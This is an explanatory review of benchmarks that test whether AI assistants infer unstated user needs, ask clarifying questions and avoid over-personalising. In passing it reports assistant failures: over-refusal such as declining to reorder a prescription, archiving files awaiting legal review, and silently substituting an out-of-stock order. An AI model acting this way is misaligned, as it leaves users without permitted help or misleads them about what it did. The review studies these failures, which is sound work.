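Many assistants acted before checking the situation. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture whose audio was playing through an Apple TV in Room 204, which had its own caption settings. Most assistants turned on captions on the iPhone instead. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the audio was playing and turned on captions there. Eight models made this kind of mistake, which occurred in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending audio or video to another device. This mistake is more dangerous when the action is hard to reverse. When asked to archive old documents, 68% of assistants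 did not check each file's review status and archived files marked as awaiting legal review.

Other assistants found the right feature but only partly set it up, as with the AirPods. A user at a theatre rehearsal wants the phone's light to flash when someone calls. The phone was in silent mode, and assistants turned on the flash but not the second setting it needs in that mode, so the user would have missed every call.

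The third pattern was leaving temporary changes in place. For example, one user asks for less on-screen motion while editing a video, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. In 64% of requests with a time limit like this, assistants did not plan to change the setting back. Whether they should have is debatable, because an automatic change would bring the motion back while the user was still working if the session overran, and some users would prefer a reminder.

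A few scenarios fail the discoverability condition. In one, the phone's language is Swahili and its region is Kenya, but live captions do not support Swahili. The expected solution is to use British English captions and leave the phone's language unchanged. Assistants missed this solution in 88% of the relevant scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that the scenario may test knowledge of Apple's software more than the ability to infer what a user wants.

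### From the test score to everyday use

As with HorizonBench, the failure rates do not apply to ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed the scenarios to make models fail. One language model drafted a scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model received a record of it and instructions to change the scenario slightly so that the next attempt would fail. The suggested changes included adding a time limit or a side effect that breaks something later. The process repeated until an attempt failed or the rounds ran out.

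After people had reviewed the drafts, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model met every criterion and at least one met no more than 70% of them. Suppose five models all handle the same 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, and each handles half of the remaining 100, with at least one model succeeding and one failing on each request. The filter would discard the 900, and each model would score 50% on the test despite having handled 95% of the original requests. The filter also discards scenarios that every model fails, which raises the scores, so readers cannot infer the failure rate in ordinary use from the pass rate.

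This filter is useful because a success shows that the scenario is possible and that an assistant can satisfy the hidden requirement, by skill or by luck. It does not show that users would agree with the requirement, so Sirdeshmukh and Wetter relied on people to judge that. An author revised each draft, and two experts independently checked that the requirement was discoverable without tricks, that people in general would share the expectation, and that the pass conditions were objective. All the reviewers had to agree.

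Such a small group can easily share an assumption that others would reject. In an example from Labelbox, a user asks the assistant to delete old interview recordings to free up storage. Four recordings are older than the 90 days set by a retention policy, and two of those are attached to unfinished reminders. Gemini 3 Flash passed by keeping those two, while GPT-5.2-pro and Claude Opus 4.6 failed by deleting all four. Someone who still needs the recordings would agree with this grading. But if the policy limits how long a researcher may keep recordings of other people, keeping the two files breaks a promise to the people interviewed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their requirements may not reflect the expectations of users from other cultures, age groups or technical backgrounds.

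Asking the user would settle many of these doubts, but the assistants had no way to ask. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this by saying that assistants often work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome, and that asking at the right time is a separate skill to measure. The evaluation therefore gives no credit to an assistant that would have asked before deleting anything.

Claude Opus 4.5 both simulates the phone and takes the test, which also raises a concern about circularity. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reply that it has no discretion when it simulates the phone. They say it treats careful and careless assistants alike because the file specifies each response and Claude cannot see the rubric. They also say that identical actions produce identical results, citing a consistency of 98.6%, but according to the appendix, that figure measures whether the same type of action changes the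 same settings. When they repeated an action with identical details, the response and the changes matched exactly in 93.3% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 gained no obvious advantage, since it scored below both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-pro, but inconsistencies in the simulated phone could still make some results less reliable.

The marking raises a similar question, since GPT-5.2 judges its own results and those of its close relatives. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter answer that the judge only checks concrete facts, such as whether the balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, and does not decide whether the behaviour seems reasonable. This answer is convincing for the AirPods scenario, where a short program could do the marking just as well. For criteria about a sequence of actions, they say a language model helps match varied behaviour to abstract requirements, which leaves more room for interpretation. They compared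 the judge with human markers on a random sample of scenarios and found "high agreement", but they give no figure in the paper or its appendix.

### Piecing together a personal constraint

Almost anyone would want to hear their half of a podcast, but many unstated constraints apply to only one person. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has always liked spicy food and recently had a wisdom tooth out. When the user asks for dinner, the assistant should order something soft. Assistants can often recall the extraction when asked about it, but still order a spicy meal because nothing in the dinner request relates to it.

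A test of this kind of requirement is fair only if the user's history contains the evidence for it; general agreement about dinner isn't enough. The assistant also needs common knowledge to draw the right conclusion from that evidence, and people can disagree about the conclusion. In another example, a user who likes spicy food has caught a cold, and the test's correct answer is a mild meal, although some people with a cold want very spicy soup.

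Song and colleagues' test, IBA-Bench, has 6,962 tasks in 66 kinds of situation, from writing a CV to booking a medical appointment. GPT-5.1 generated the data from 400 invented people. Each has a fairly stable background and personality, and a current state and role that may change and conflict with earlier behaviour. Users rarely state a preference plainly in the conversation history. A user might instead reveal a liking for short reports by repeatedly cutting down long drafts. Relevant exchanges occur about once in every 100 turns.

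The assistant then has to produce either a text or the details of an order. In the example of the cold, it fills in a food-delivery form, and the test checks whether the meal is mild, Western and priced between 20 and 30 yuan. The assistant entered "under 30" for the price and got full marks, although that would also allow a 12-yuan meal.

Song and colleagues report the average share of criteria met, but not how often all of them are met. In one example, a user asking for a diet plan wants to gain muscle, eat breakfast every day and get at most 20% of calories from fat. The plan scores 67% because it includes nuts and avocado, which might put it over the fat limit.

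| System | Average criteria met |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with a search of the history | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with a search of the history | 69.2% |
| IBA-Agent, running DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.9% |

An assistant that met each criterion independently 69.2% of the time would fully complete only about a third of tasks with three criteria, and 80% of the tasks have at least three. The table's figures are averages from three model judges that differed widely, giving GPT-5.1 scores from 59.8% to 76.7% for the same work. All three judges ranked IBA-Agent first, so that result is more reliable than any individual percentage.

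Claude Code, a general-purpose agent program, did better than a simple search on writing tasks (80.5% against 68.1%) but much worse on everyday purchases (60.9% against 79.8%). IBA-Agent, which Song and colleagues built, first searches the history several times for different kinds of evidence, such as past complaints, habits and trade-offs between cost and quality. It then writes down how each preference should affect the task before it acts. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, removing the more thorough search lowered the score of a simpler version from 78.8% to 70.5%, so finding the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. Using it is also difficult. Every model Song and colleagues compared did better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them.

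To check the data, two people rated 200 tasks on whether they were plausible, coherent and true to the invented user. They gave the same rating 80.2% of the time overall and 73.2% of the time on plausibility. Two sets of ratings from GPT-5.4 agreed 94.0% of the time, so checking the data only with a language model would have hidden much of the human disagreement. Song and colleagues revised about 10% of the tasks as a result. These ratings do not show whether a person who read the history would infer the same hidden requirements.

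### Deciding whether to act at all

In IBA-Bench the assistant always goes ahead with the task, but sometimes an assistant should not. In one *P-ContextBench* example (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026), a user says they feel fine this week and asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The user's messages and calendar contain evidence about the medication, and the assistant should not approve the idea.

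P-ContextBench has 4,810 questions about 100 invented people. Each person began as a short profile based on US population data. A language model expanded the profile through an interview of more than 100 questions about family, work, health, money and daily routine. The researchers extracted 10,088 facts from the interviews and generated messages and calendar entries that hint at them. Someone's illness might show up only as trips to the pharmacy and payments for prescriptions.

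Brown and colleagues tested whether the facts could be discovered from the user's data. GPT-5.5 wrote four or five related messages or calendar entries for each small group of facts, and GPT-5.4 tried to recover the facts from those entries alone. The researchers had entries rewritten if GPT-5.4 could not recover the facts with high confidence or if an entry made a fact too obvious. About 87% of the final entries passed on the first attempt. This is a stronger check than an author's opinion, but two models from the same developer may pick up hints that a person would not.

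For 1,463 of the questions, the assistant has to decide whether to comply, warn the user, ask for clarification, suggest an alternative or refuse. It describes its decision and cites the evidence but takes no action. A model judge gives up to 15 points for recognising the constraint, choosing the right response and supporting it with evidence. Each model answered every question three times.

| Model | Simple facts from one app, average score | Whether and how to act, average score | Whether and how to act, full marks in all three runs |
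|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.78% | 64.16% | 4.76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.09% | 54.63% | 2.98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 50.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.98% | 46.05% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.87% | 35.72% | 0.09% |

Brown and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to inconsistency between runs, but partial marks could also explain it, because the average includes them and the last column counts only full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have the same gap if it gave almost identical answers in every run and usually missed one required fact. Its average in its worst run was 63.08%, close to its overall average, so its average did not vary much between runs. The share of questions with full marks in a single run would show how much of the gap comes from inconsistency.

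Finding the evidence seems to be a smaller problem here than in IBA-Bench. The models received the complete messages and calendar, and increasing the irrelevant text from 1 to 2.5 times the amount of evidence barely changed the scores on the harder questions. But even at 2.5 times, more than a quarter of the text was evidence, so the result is a poor guide to performance on a real phone, where the only evidence might be one pharmacy receipt among thousands of messages.

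Some of the expected decisions are also open to dispute. For example, if a user with diabetes asks the assistant to buy chocolate, Brown and colleagues think it should warn the user, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative before buying anything. But the chocolate could be a birthday present, and an adult with diabetes doesn't need to be told that chocolate contains sugar. The user should decide whether their diabetes makes the purchase unacceptable. Three people checked the judge's marks on 300 questions from the whole test and agreed with more than 95% of them, which suggests that the marking is reliable but doesn't show that the decisions in the answer key are right.

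Models most often failed these questions because they did not recognise the constraint (37.53% of failures). They refused or restricted too much in 13.62% of failures and chose an unsafe action in 9.14%. A developer who responds to the low scores by making the assistant more cautious could therefore reduce unsafe actions but still leave users worse off, for example if the assistant refuses to reorder their prescription.

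## Does the assistant know when to infer and when to ask?

An assistant that can ask its user questions can avoid many of the failures described so far. But every question takes some of the user's attention, and a user who has to supply every detail might as well make the booking themselves. Tests that forbid questions can't show whether an assistant would have asked at the right moment.

### When a question is worth the interruption

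Let q be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, C the loss to the user if the assistant acts on a wrong guess, and a the loss to the user from having to answer a question. Guessing has an expected loss of qC, and asking has a loss of a, provided the answer reveals what the user wants. The assistant should therefore ask when qC > a. This simplifies Horvitz's calculation by assuming that the user definitely wants the task done.

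Suppose answering a question takes up the equivalent of one minute of the user's time. An assistant ordering groceries is 80% sure which brand of pasta the user wants, and the wrong brand would be a two-minute annoyance. Guessing loses an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, so the assistant should guess. It is also 80% sure that tomorrow's dinner is for two. If five people turn up, fixing the mistake takes an hour, so guessing loses an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes and the assistant should ask. The break-even probability of a mistake is the time a question takes divided by the time a mistake wastes, which is 50% for the pasta and under 2% for the dinner.

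Even a strong habit may not justify guessing. For the user who has booked for two on each of the last thirty Fridays, the chance of a different number this Friday might be 3%. The expected loss from guessing is then 1.8 minutes, still slightly more than the loss from asking. A confirmation card that the user reads makes C very small, so guessing becomes the better choice.

Questions also take less effort to answer when they are asked together. If the assistant already has to ask about the time, adding the party size to the same message may take the user only five more seconds. The rule depends on a realistic q, because an assistant that is 99% sure even of its wrong guesses will almost never ask.

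### One user, 130 requests

The request to book "my usual restaurant" comes from iPrefBench, which Ning and colleagues at Apple and Ohio State University published in October 2026. The test has 130 underspecified requests, all from an invented user, Jordan Avery. An agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps by looking at screenshots and tapping, typing or swiping, and it can send Jordan a question. Before each task, the agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as bank transfers, messages and restaurant bookings. The simulated Jordan has instructions to answer only what the agent asks.

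Ning and colleagues labelled every missing detail as inferable or ask-only. Reviewers checked that the log supported each inferable detail with an explicit fact or a dominant pattern, and edited the log where the evidence was mixed. They also made sure the log did not reveal the ask-only details. Where possible, they chose values that differed from the apps' defaults, so an agent would rarely succeed by accepting them. About 58% of the tasks have at least one ask-only detail.

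The rubrics separate operations, such as making a reservation, from choices that depend on the user, such as the restaurant and the time. Two further measures cover the questions. For task t, let Uₜ be the set of ask-only details, Qₜ the list of separate pieces of information the agent requested, and Eₜ the set of ask-only details among those requests. Summing over all tasks:

recall = Σ|Eₜ| / Σ|Uₜ|

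precision = Σ|Eₜ| / Σ|Qₜ|

Suppose an agent asks Jordan which restaurant to book and at what time, but not for how many people. The time and the party size are ask-only, and the agent requested one of them, so its recall is 1/2. Its question about the restaurant was needless because the log contains the answer, so only one of its two requests was necessary and its precision is also 1/2. If it had asked about all three details, recall would be 1 and precision 2/3. If it had booked without asking anything, recall would be 0 and the task would have no effect on its precision. An agent can therefore reach high precision by hardly ever asking.

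| Agent | Full task success | Operations completed | Inferable criteria met | Ask-only criteria met | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
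| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

With 130 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the order of agents ranked next to each other is uncertain. For every agent, the gap between operating the phone and satisfying Jordan is far larger than this margin.

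Claude Opus 5 sent Jordan 46 messages. Its recall and precision imply that these contained about 76 separate requests, about 50 for ask-only details and 26 that were needless. Asking too little was a much bigger problem for this user than asking too much, since the assistant made one needless request for every five tasks but left more than 60 ask-only details unasked.

Some of the successes were lucky. Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9% of the ask-only details but met 39.3% of the ask-only criteria. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first pools all details and the second averages over tasks. But even if every detail Kimi K3 asked for had belonged to a different task, its questions could explain only about 24 of the 39 percentage points. Guesses and default values must account for the rest, even though the reviewers tried to prevent this. In real use, such an agent would sometimes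 make the right booking without good evidence for it.

### How the agents went wrong

Ning and colleagues read through the failed attempts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. The agent got at least one user-dependent detail wrong in 89% of Claude's failed attempts and 84% of Qwen's.

Sometimes the agent overlooked a detail it could learn only by asking. When Jordan asked for a round trip without giving dates, an agent kept the travel app's default dates. In other cases the agent noticed the gap but guessed. When Jordan wanted a ride "with friends", the agent assumed a group of at most four and ordered a car that was one seat short. Qwen3.8-27B often mentions asking in its written reasoning, then guesses anyway.

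Agents made similar mistakes with details they could have inferred. One booked a Japanese pub without noticing that Jordan always chooses a seating type, usually the bar at such places. Another started recording a run as Jordan's "usual morning workout", although Jordan had switched to cycling a month earlier. The wording of the agents' questions was rarely the problem. When Ning and colleagues scored the agents' messages on whether they were specific and answerable, nearly all got full marks.

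Agents asked more readily when the option Jordan prefers was unavailable. In the 13 tasks where this happened, they asked 2.3 times as many questions, and every agent met more of the ask-only criteria than it did overall. They still made some poor decisions. One agent found that Jordan's cream-coloured tumbler was out of stock, ordered a pink one and did not mention the change. Another used all its remaining steps on ten different searches for a steak the shop did not have.

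In 11 other tasks, Jordan's instruction contradicts a habit. For example, Jordan usually takes the cheapest type of ride but asks for a premium one for a special trip. The agent doesn't need to ask, because the explicit instruction should override the inferred preference. Agents still got Jordan's choices right less often in these tasks than on the whole test, even though they completed the operations about as often. The same happened in ten tasks where Jordan's preference had recently changed. A single task shifts the score of an 11-task group by about nine percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

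Giving an agent more history helped it infer but not ask. Qwen3.8-27B met 35% of the inferable criteria with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. The full log brought no further gain. Its recall on asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more of the log. A longer record may give the agent more material for a plausible guess, so improving its memory could make it worse at noticing when information is missing.

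### Asking before starting

The agents were already instructed, as part of their ordinary instructions, to ask when a detail mattered and they could not settle it confidently. Ning and colleagues then added a phase before the task in which the agent looked for details that the log left open and wrote a question about each one.

| Agent | Full task success | Inferable criteria met | Ask-only criteria met | Recall | Precision |
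|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with added phase | 53.8% | 73.9% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with added phase | 35.4% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 asked for most of the ask-only details after the change, but more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Ning and colleagues regard this as a trade-off between guessing silently and burdening the user. The ask-or-guess rule helps judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Based on the figures, Claude Sonnet 5 made about 180 more requests than before and completed 19 more tasks, or nine to ten more requests per additional success. If each request takes ten seconds to answer, each additional success takes about a minute and a half of the user's time. Most people would accept that to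 get a flight on the right date, but perhaps not to get the right brand of pasta.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed almost half the tasks even with 85% recall. Its score on inferable details did not improve, and it completed slightly fewer of the required operations.

### What one invented user leaves out

Every iPrefBench result depends on a model judge. Ning and colleagues checked the judge against human marks on 100 attempts and found that the two agreed on 95.7% of rubric criteria and 97.0% of decisions about full success. Agreement on recall and precision was also above 93%. Only one person marked each attempt, so the study didn't measure how often human markers agree with each other. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave similar results on all the attempts in the main comparison. The researchers also checked 89 replies from the simulated user and found that 86 were accurate and answered exactly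 what the agent had asked. These checks make it unlikely that marking errors explain the low scores.

Having only one user is a more serious limitation. The 130 tasks sample many parts of Jordan's life, but they don't show how scores vary between people. An agent can infer more from the log of someone who eats at the same three restaurants than from that of someone who has just moved to a new city, so a detail that is inferable for the first person may be ask-only for the second. People also differ in how much they mind questions, and an agent that suits a patient user could frustrate a busy one.

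The labels leave out the hardest decisions. Reviewers edited the log until each inferable detail had clear support, so the agent can guess those details with near certainty, while guessing the rest is mostly luck. It can therefore do well without weighing how much a mistake would matter. The user with thirty Friday bookings for two falls between these groups, and the right decision for that user depends on C. Researchers could test such cases by keeping the mixed evidence in the log and asking several people whether they would want the assistant to ask.

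### Choosing what to ask

An assistant that decides to ask still has to choose the right question. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in dialogue. A simulated user holds some hidden information and answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn and attempts the task after each answer. A model judge then decides whether the attempt satisfies all the hidden information. The conversation ends at the first success or when the turns run out.

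The simplest version is the game of 20 Questions, where the hidden information is an object such as a fruit or a landmark. If each yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, 20 questions can distinguish about a million objects (2²⁰). GPT-4o-mini identified 93% of the fruits when it was told that the object was a fruit, but only 20% when it was not. It identified almost all the animals either way, probably because assistants tended to start by asking whether the object was a living thing.

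The other two versions involve real preferences. In one, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formality, then dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed up an interest in Indian food with questions about regions, regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth turn. A broad question about restrictions would have been the best opening, since the answer could rule out many restaurants at once.

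Results depended heavily on the subject. With three hidden preferences, the four models succeeded on 87–93% of medical care questions but only 17–50% of shopping questions. Each subject had only ten users, but the gap is too wide to be due to sampling chance. It may partly reflect differences in how easily an ordinary answer happens to satisfy the preferences.

In the last version, the assistant summarises a text for a user with specific preferences, such as more about a dog's medical treatment and less about its emotional story. Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested a more active user, who saw a draft summary each turn and could comment on it instead of answering the assistant's question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% on patent documents and from 71% to 98% on Wikipedia articles. Showing a draft can be a good alternative to asking, at least for a summary that the user can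 easily read and revise. It would work less well for an order that has already gone out. A real reader might also have less exact preferences than the simulated user and not notice what the draft lacks.

The models in this study are small and now old, so the scores don't describe current assistants. The judge is another weakness, since three Claude models reviewed its work and found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations. The design also requires a question every turn, so the assistant never has to decide whether to ask. Nor does it have to decide when it knows enough, because it gets several attempts and the judge ends the conversation as soon as one succeeds. A real assistant has to make that decision before it books a restaurant.

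### Who has to bring up the missing requirement

If a user corrects every mistake, the final result may be good even though the assistant anticipated nothing. *π-Bench* (2026) separates the quality of the result from how much the assistant anticipated. It has 100 tasks for five invented users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, with 20 sessions each. The assistant works in a shared folder that keeps files from earlier sessions, so a naming convention agreed in one session may matter in a later one.

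Each task has hidden requirements. The assistant can satisfy a requirement unprompted, ask a question aimed at it, or do neither, in which case the simulated user brings it up. The proactivity score is the share of requirements that the assistant satisfies unprompted or asks about. Suppose a client presentation has five hidden requirements. The assistant applies the usual file name and the usual charts unprompted, asks about the length, and leaves the user to bring up the other two. Its proactivity score is 3/5, or 60%. A separate completeness score is the average share of checklist items that the work satisfies.

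| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Satisfied unprompted | Asked about | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% | 50.2% | 11.3% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 44.3% | 9.9% | 45.9% |

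The last three columns are calculated over all the requirements pooled together, while proactivity is an average over tasks, so the figures do not add up exactly. The pharmacist's tasks contain 195 of the 524 requirements, so they count for more in the pooled figures.

Kimi K2.5 came within four points of GPT-5.4 on completeness but trailed it by 24 points on proactivity. A test that scored only the finished work would rate them nearly equal, even though Kimi K2.5's users had to specify much more themselves. Completeness scores are especially misleading for some kinds of work. When assistants prepared legal matters for a colleague to take over, they averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could often draft the document, but the user had to point out missing papers and unfinished steps.

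Past sessions helped assistants anticipate what users needed. *π-Bench* reports an experiment in which three models attempted tasks that depended on earlier sessions, with and without those sessions. Removing the earlier sessions lowered proactivity by 9.5 points on average but completeness by only 2.5, because the user eventually supplied the missing information.

Proactivity gives equal credit for acting and asking, so an assistant that asks about a naming convention the user explained last week scores as well as one that remembers it. Questions about anything else don't affect the score, however many there are. A correct guess earns full credit even if the assistant had no evidence for it. These rules suit a study of who does the work of specifying a task, but a developer who trained an assistant to maximise proactivity could end up with one that asks constantly.

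### Impossible requests and actions that need approval

Some questions only become necessary after the assistant has started. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, adapted fully specified tasks in nine simulated apps so that the assistant has to consult the user. They wrote 516 tasks, each of which involves one or more of three situations:

- The request is underspecified. The user wants to attach a workout note to an email, and there are two such notes.
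- The request is infeasible. The user wants an alarm four days before a flight that leaves this week, and that time has already passed.
- The action needs approval. The user's brother has sent money for some shopping, and the amount does not match the prices of the items on his list.

Each task includes a list of questions and answers covering what only the user knows, and the simulated user may reveal nothing else. To pass, the assistant must ask every required question and leave the apps in the correct final state. An assistant that guesses correctly without asking therefore fails, whereas in iPrefBench a correct guess can count as a success.

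Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 48.6% of all tasks and 35.7% of those that combine two or three situations. GPT-5.5 passed 41.8%. When Chen, Trivedi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all the user's answers in advance, it passed 78.1%, close to its 85.3% on the original tasks. This comparison slightly overstates how hard it is to ask, because the version with answers supplied required no questions. Even so, most failures seem to come from missing information rather than trouble with the apps. When the user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 still reached the correct final state in 24.5% of the underspecified tasks, so guessing works fairly often here too.

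Asking the user did not guarantee success. Some assistants got the right answer but then forgot a condition from the original request. Others put several questions in one message, which saves the user time, but then matched the answers to the wrong questions.

The approval tasks are easier than they may sound, because the user often states in the request when the assistant should check with them. In the shopping example, the user explains that the brother is forgetful and asks the assistant to confirm if the amounts differ. This tests whether an assistant follows an explicit constraint. Without that instruction, the assistant would have to estimate C itself to decide whether a purchase is unusual enough to need approval.

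### Which mistakes each test can detect

In all three tests with recent models, assistants often failed to notice missing information. No agent in iPrefBench averaged more than 0.35 questions per task, and assistants in *π-Bench* asked about only 8–12% of hidden requirements. In AppWorld-UL, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues report recall, the share of required questions asked, for 11 combinations of model and agent software. Recall was lower for underspecified requests than for infeasible ones in all 11. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, asked 81.4% of the required questions when a request was infeasible and 61.8% when it was underspecified. The agents in iPrefBench also asked more when an item was unavailable. An error message or an unavailable item is a visible sign of a problem, while a travel app with dates already filled in gives no sign that information is missing.

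The tests disagree about what should happen to a needless question or a lucky guess.

| Test | What the assistant knows about the user | Effect of a needless question | Effect of a correct guess at something it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Log of 3,051 events | Lowers precision but not task success | Counts towards task success but not recall |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | Nothing | Uses up a turn | Counts as success |
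| *π-Bench* | Earlier sessions and files | None on either score | Counts as proactive |
| Chen, Trivedi and colleagues | Data in the user's apps, but no record prepared for inference | Lowers precision but not task success | Fails the task |

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues deliberately leave precision out of their main score because their tasks often have several valid solutions, so a question missing from their list may still be reasonable. Their tasks also lack a user history that would make some questions redundant, which makes it harder to tell which ones waste the user's time. Ning and colleagues can identify these because they labelled every detail, but they had to make the evidence tidier than a real person's.

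None of the four tests measures how serious a mistake is. Suppose two assistants each handle a grocery order and a restaurant booking, and each task has one ask-only detail. The first asks about the pasta and wrongly guesses the party size. The second asks about the party size and wrongly guesses the pasta. Both have a recall of 1/2, a precision of 1 and one success in two tasks. With the figures used earlier, the first assistant takes up 61 minutes of its user's time and the second takes up 3. A test could capture this difference by assigning a penalty to each question and to a mistake on each detail, then adding up the penalties. The designers would need to get the penalties from users, since a wrong party size may ruin one person's evening but mean only an extra chair for another.

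## Does the assistant know when to leave personal information out?

A vegetarian user asks an assistant where to take a client who wants steak. The assistant remembers the user's diet and suggests six vegetarian restaurants. This is over-personalisation, because the assistant has applied the user's diet to the client's meal. Ignoring the diet would also be wrong, since the user will be eating there too. A good answer would be a steakhouse with a decent vegetarian main course.

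### Two error rates

PrefEval, the test with the seafood allergy and the trip to Japan, cannot detect this mistake because the planted preference is relevant to every question. To detect it, a test must also include requests that a stored preference should not affect. It should then measure both the share of relevant preferences that the assistant ignores and the share of irrelevant preferences that it applies.

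A single accuracy figure can hide whether an assistant ignores relevant preferences or applies irrelevant ones. Suppose a test pairs each of 100 stored preferences with a request, and 20 of them are relevant to their request. An assistant that applies every preference ignores none of the relevant ones but wrongly applies all the others, so its accuracy is 20%. An assistant with no memory ignores all the relevant ones but wrongly applies none, so its accuracy is 80%. If 80 of the preferences were relevant instead, the two scores would swap, even though both assistants behaved as before.

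### RPEval

In January 2026, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, introduced RPEval, a test that pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. Each pair has one of three labels:

- Ignore: the preference should not affect the answer, such as a liking for blue when the user wants a reading list.
- Support: the preference can improve the answer, but general suggestions are welcome too, such as a liking for spicy food when the user wants a restaurant.
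- Dominate: the answer must follow the preference, such as a vegetarian diet when the user orders their own dinner.

Dominate roughly corresponds to a constraint, and Support to a preference in the narrower sense. Of RPEval's 8,255 pairs, 5,012 have the label Ignore. Feng and colleagues count all 3,000 items in PrefEval as Dominate.

GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and then invented preferences to fit each label. Two people independently labelled about 1,000 of the pairs. Anyone who disagreed with the model's label then read its explanation and either accepted the label or kept their own. The researchers dropped a pair if anyone kept their own label, which left 953 for the test. The test cases therefore look more clear-cut than real ones, because the most debatable pairs are gone and people accepted some of the remaining labels only after reading the model's explanation.

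The explicit version of the test states each preference in a sentence. The implicit version uses a short conversation from which the model has to infer the preference. In one experiment, models chose a label for each preference. The table shows their accuracy on the explicit version with one preference at a time.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
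| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Handling several preferences at once was much harder for the models than inferring one. Accuracy on Ignore differed by no more than ten percentage points between the two versions. People labelled every preference correctly for 73% of requests with several preferences, and the models did so for 2–6%.

The models also wrote answers, which GPT-4.1 judged. GPT-5 handled the preference correctly in every Support and Dominate case but in only 7% of Ignore cases. It would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of Dominate items.

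The judge also rated the severity of five kinds of error in each answer.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Filter bubble | A parent who likes protein asks for vegetable dishes for a child, and nearly every recipe contains meat, tofu or eggs |
| Redundant information | A packing list for camping with a dog includes bowls to match the owner's tableware |
| Under-personalisation | A user who dislikes films over two hours gets three longer ones |
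| Low feasibility | A family trip with children includes a hike on a wild part of the Great Wall, because the parent likes challenging routes |
| Verbose generation | Advice on calming crafts for a child keeps returning to the parent's video games |

Filter bubbles and redundant information were common, while under-personalisation was rare. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The written answers fit this conclusion. The small Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 46% of Ignore cases, and the three larger models succeeded in 7% or fewer. But Qwen2.5-7B was the worst of the four at labelling those cases, so the evidence for a general trend is weak.

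Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how a user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to count. "Where can I take a client who wants steak?" would be a strange way to ask for vegetarian restaurants. Let q be the request, m the stored preferences and i a possible intention, such as wanting the diet ignored. Then:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

A language model ranks the user's possible intentions on two factors. The first is how likely a user with that intention would be to word the request this way, and the second is how likely such a user is to have that intention at all. The method then picks the intention with the best combined rank. With this method, GPT-5's success on Ignore cases rose from 7% to 72%, and it still handled every Support and Dominate case correctly. When a request came with several preferences, it handled all of them correctly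 only 25% of the time.

### Deciding and answering

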